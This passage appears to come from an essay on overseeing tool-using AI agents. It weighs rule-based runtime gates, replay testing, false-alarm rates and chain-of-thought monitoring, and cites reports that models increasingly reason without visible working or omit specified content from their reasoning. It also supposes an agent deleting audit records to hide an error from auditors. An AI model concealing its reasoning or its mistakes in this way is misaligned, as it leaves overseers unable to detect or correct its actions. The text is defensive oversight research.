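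One set of rules from the compiler's development rejected 95.9% of the calls in runs that had completed their tasks. Replaying rules on old logs is an easy way to find ones that are too strict. Replaying works less well for rules that are too lenient, because a log of successful work may not contain the action that the rule should have blocked. A decision by the final gates takes microseconds. In simulated banking tasks, three rules stopped all nine families of attack, and in three other settings at most 3.6% of attacks succeeded.

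People can avoid translation by writing the rules themselves in terms of the agent's tools and their inputs, as in *AgentLTL* (2026), but Siu and colleagues found that people often misjudge what temporal formulas allow. Generic rules for every agent would save this work, but they can raise false alarms. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked recorded runs against formal rules, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that their generic rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

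### Can language models predict what an action will do?

A gate has to recognize a harmful action before it takes effect. The evidence on how well language models do this is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules from safety guidelines and a few examples. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. By the usual definitions, this would mean that about 96% of the blocked actions were dangerous and that the rules caught about 71% of the dangerous actions. But they also give 95.56% as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, so it isn't clear whether the rules more often missed dangerous actions or blocked safe ones.

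The individual errors are more informative. The model's code did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. To prevent spills, it banned all pouring, even watering plants. For the coding agent, it tended to protect only the sensitive files that its examples mentioned. In the migration, such a rule might protect the "orders" and "customers" tables but let the agent delete "orders_archive".

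Models much stronger than o1 now exist and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even a perfect reasoner can't predict what the old cleanup script will delete without reading it or trying it on a copy. Letting the checker get this kind of information may therefore help more than using a better model.

### When the agent changes its plan

Approving the whole plan at 09:00 does little good if the agent revises it at 09:10. If the agent revises the plan every ten minutes, a 24-hour task has 144 versions, and the loss rule would require a new set of counterfactual runs for each. The backup rule avoids this problem because a gate checks each deletion, whatever plan it belongs to.

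Blocking a call can cause the agent to revise its plan, so it matters what the gate does next. Miculicich and colleagues compare four responses: end the task, block only the forbidden action, halt the tool without giving the agent any result, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan. Even ending the task carries risk, since in the migration it could leave half the records on a server that shuts down at midnight.

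*MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent more specific help. When the system blocks a call, it names a step that has to come first or suggests permitted inputs. For example, after blocking a deletion, it could tell the agent to make a backup. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while required steps remain. Like VeriGuard, it needs a language model to interpret tool results written in ordinary language, so its exact rules still depend on a model that may misinterpret those results.

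### Visible reasoning as evidence of goals

To apply the doctrine of double effect, an overseer must know what the agent intends, and often can't tell that from a log. Suppose the agent deletes old audit records after backing them up. It might be freeing disk space or hiding an earlier copying error from the company's auditors, and the command is the same in both cases.

Overseers can look for the answer in the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

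One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

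In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers conclude that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though the researchers call their measures imperfect.

An agent that works for a day will probably still write down most of its planning. But a single decision, such as whether to delete the audit records, may need no written reasoning. A check that depends on the agent's goals therefore rests on weaker evidence than it did a year ago, while a check of the backup rule is unaffected.

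### Simple rules or approximate judgement?

One position is that oversight should rely on simple rules that a program can check exactly, even though such rules leave out much of morality. A gate that enforces the backup rule, for example, always gives the same answer for the same facts, takes almost no time, and doesn't depend on the agent's reason for deleting something. People can also read the rule and correct it if it's wrong.

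The opposing position is that such rules miss the harms that matter, so people or models have to make approximate judgements. An agent obeys the backup rule if it backs up every table and then takes the shop offline for twenty hours, or if it does nothing all day and lets the server shut down. The company can add a rule for each harm it foresees, but *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, warns that a policy with predictable results isn't necessarily correct or complete. Exact rules also don't always raise fewer false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues' generic rules raised far more than ShieldAgent, which relies partly on a model's judgement, although the two studies used different tests.

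The second position is right about the loss rule, which no gate can apply. But a judge that misses one violated rule in ten is not good enough to protect the only copy of the company's orders. It may be good enough to look for missing settings, because somebody can restore them from a backup the next morning. Exact rules are therefore most valuable where they keep mistakes reversible, because the approximate checks can then be wrong more often without causing permanent damage.

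This division of labour doesn't cover every serious harm. If the agent uploads customer records to the wrong company, nobody can take them back, and the command may look like any other upload. The company using the agent can forbid all uploads to outside addresses, which might make the migration impossible, or it can let a person or a model judge each upload and accept that some mistakes will be permanent.
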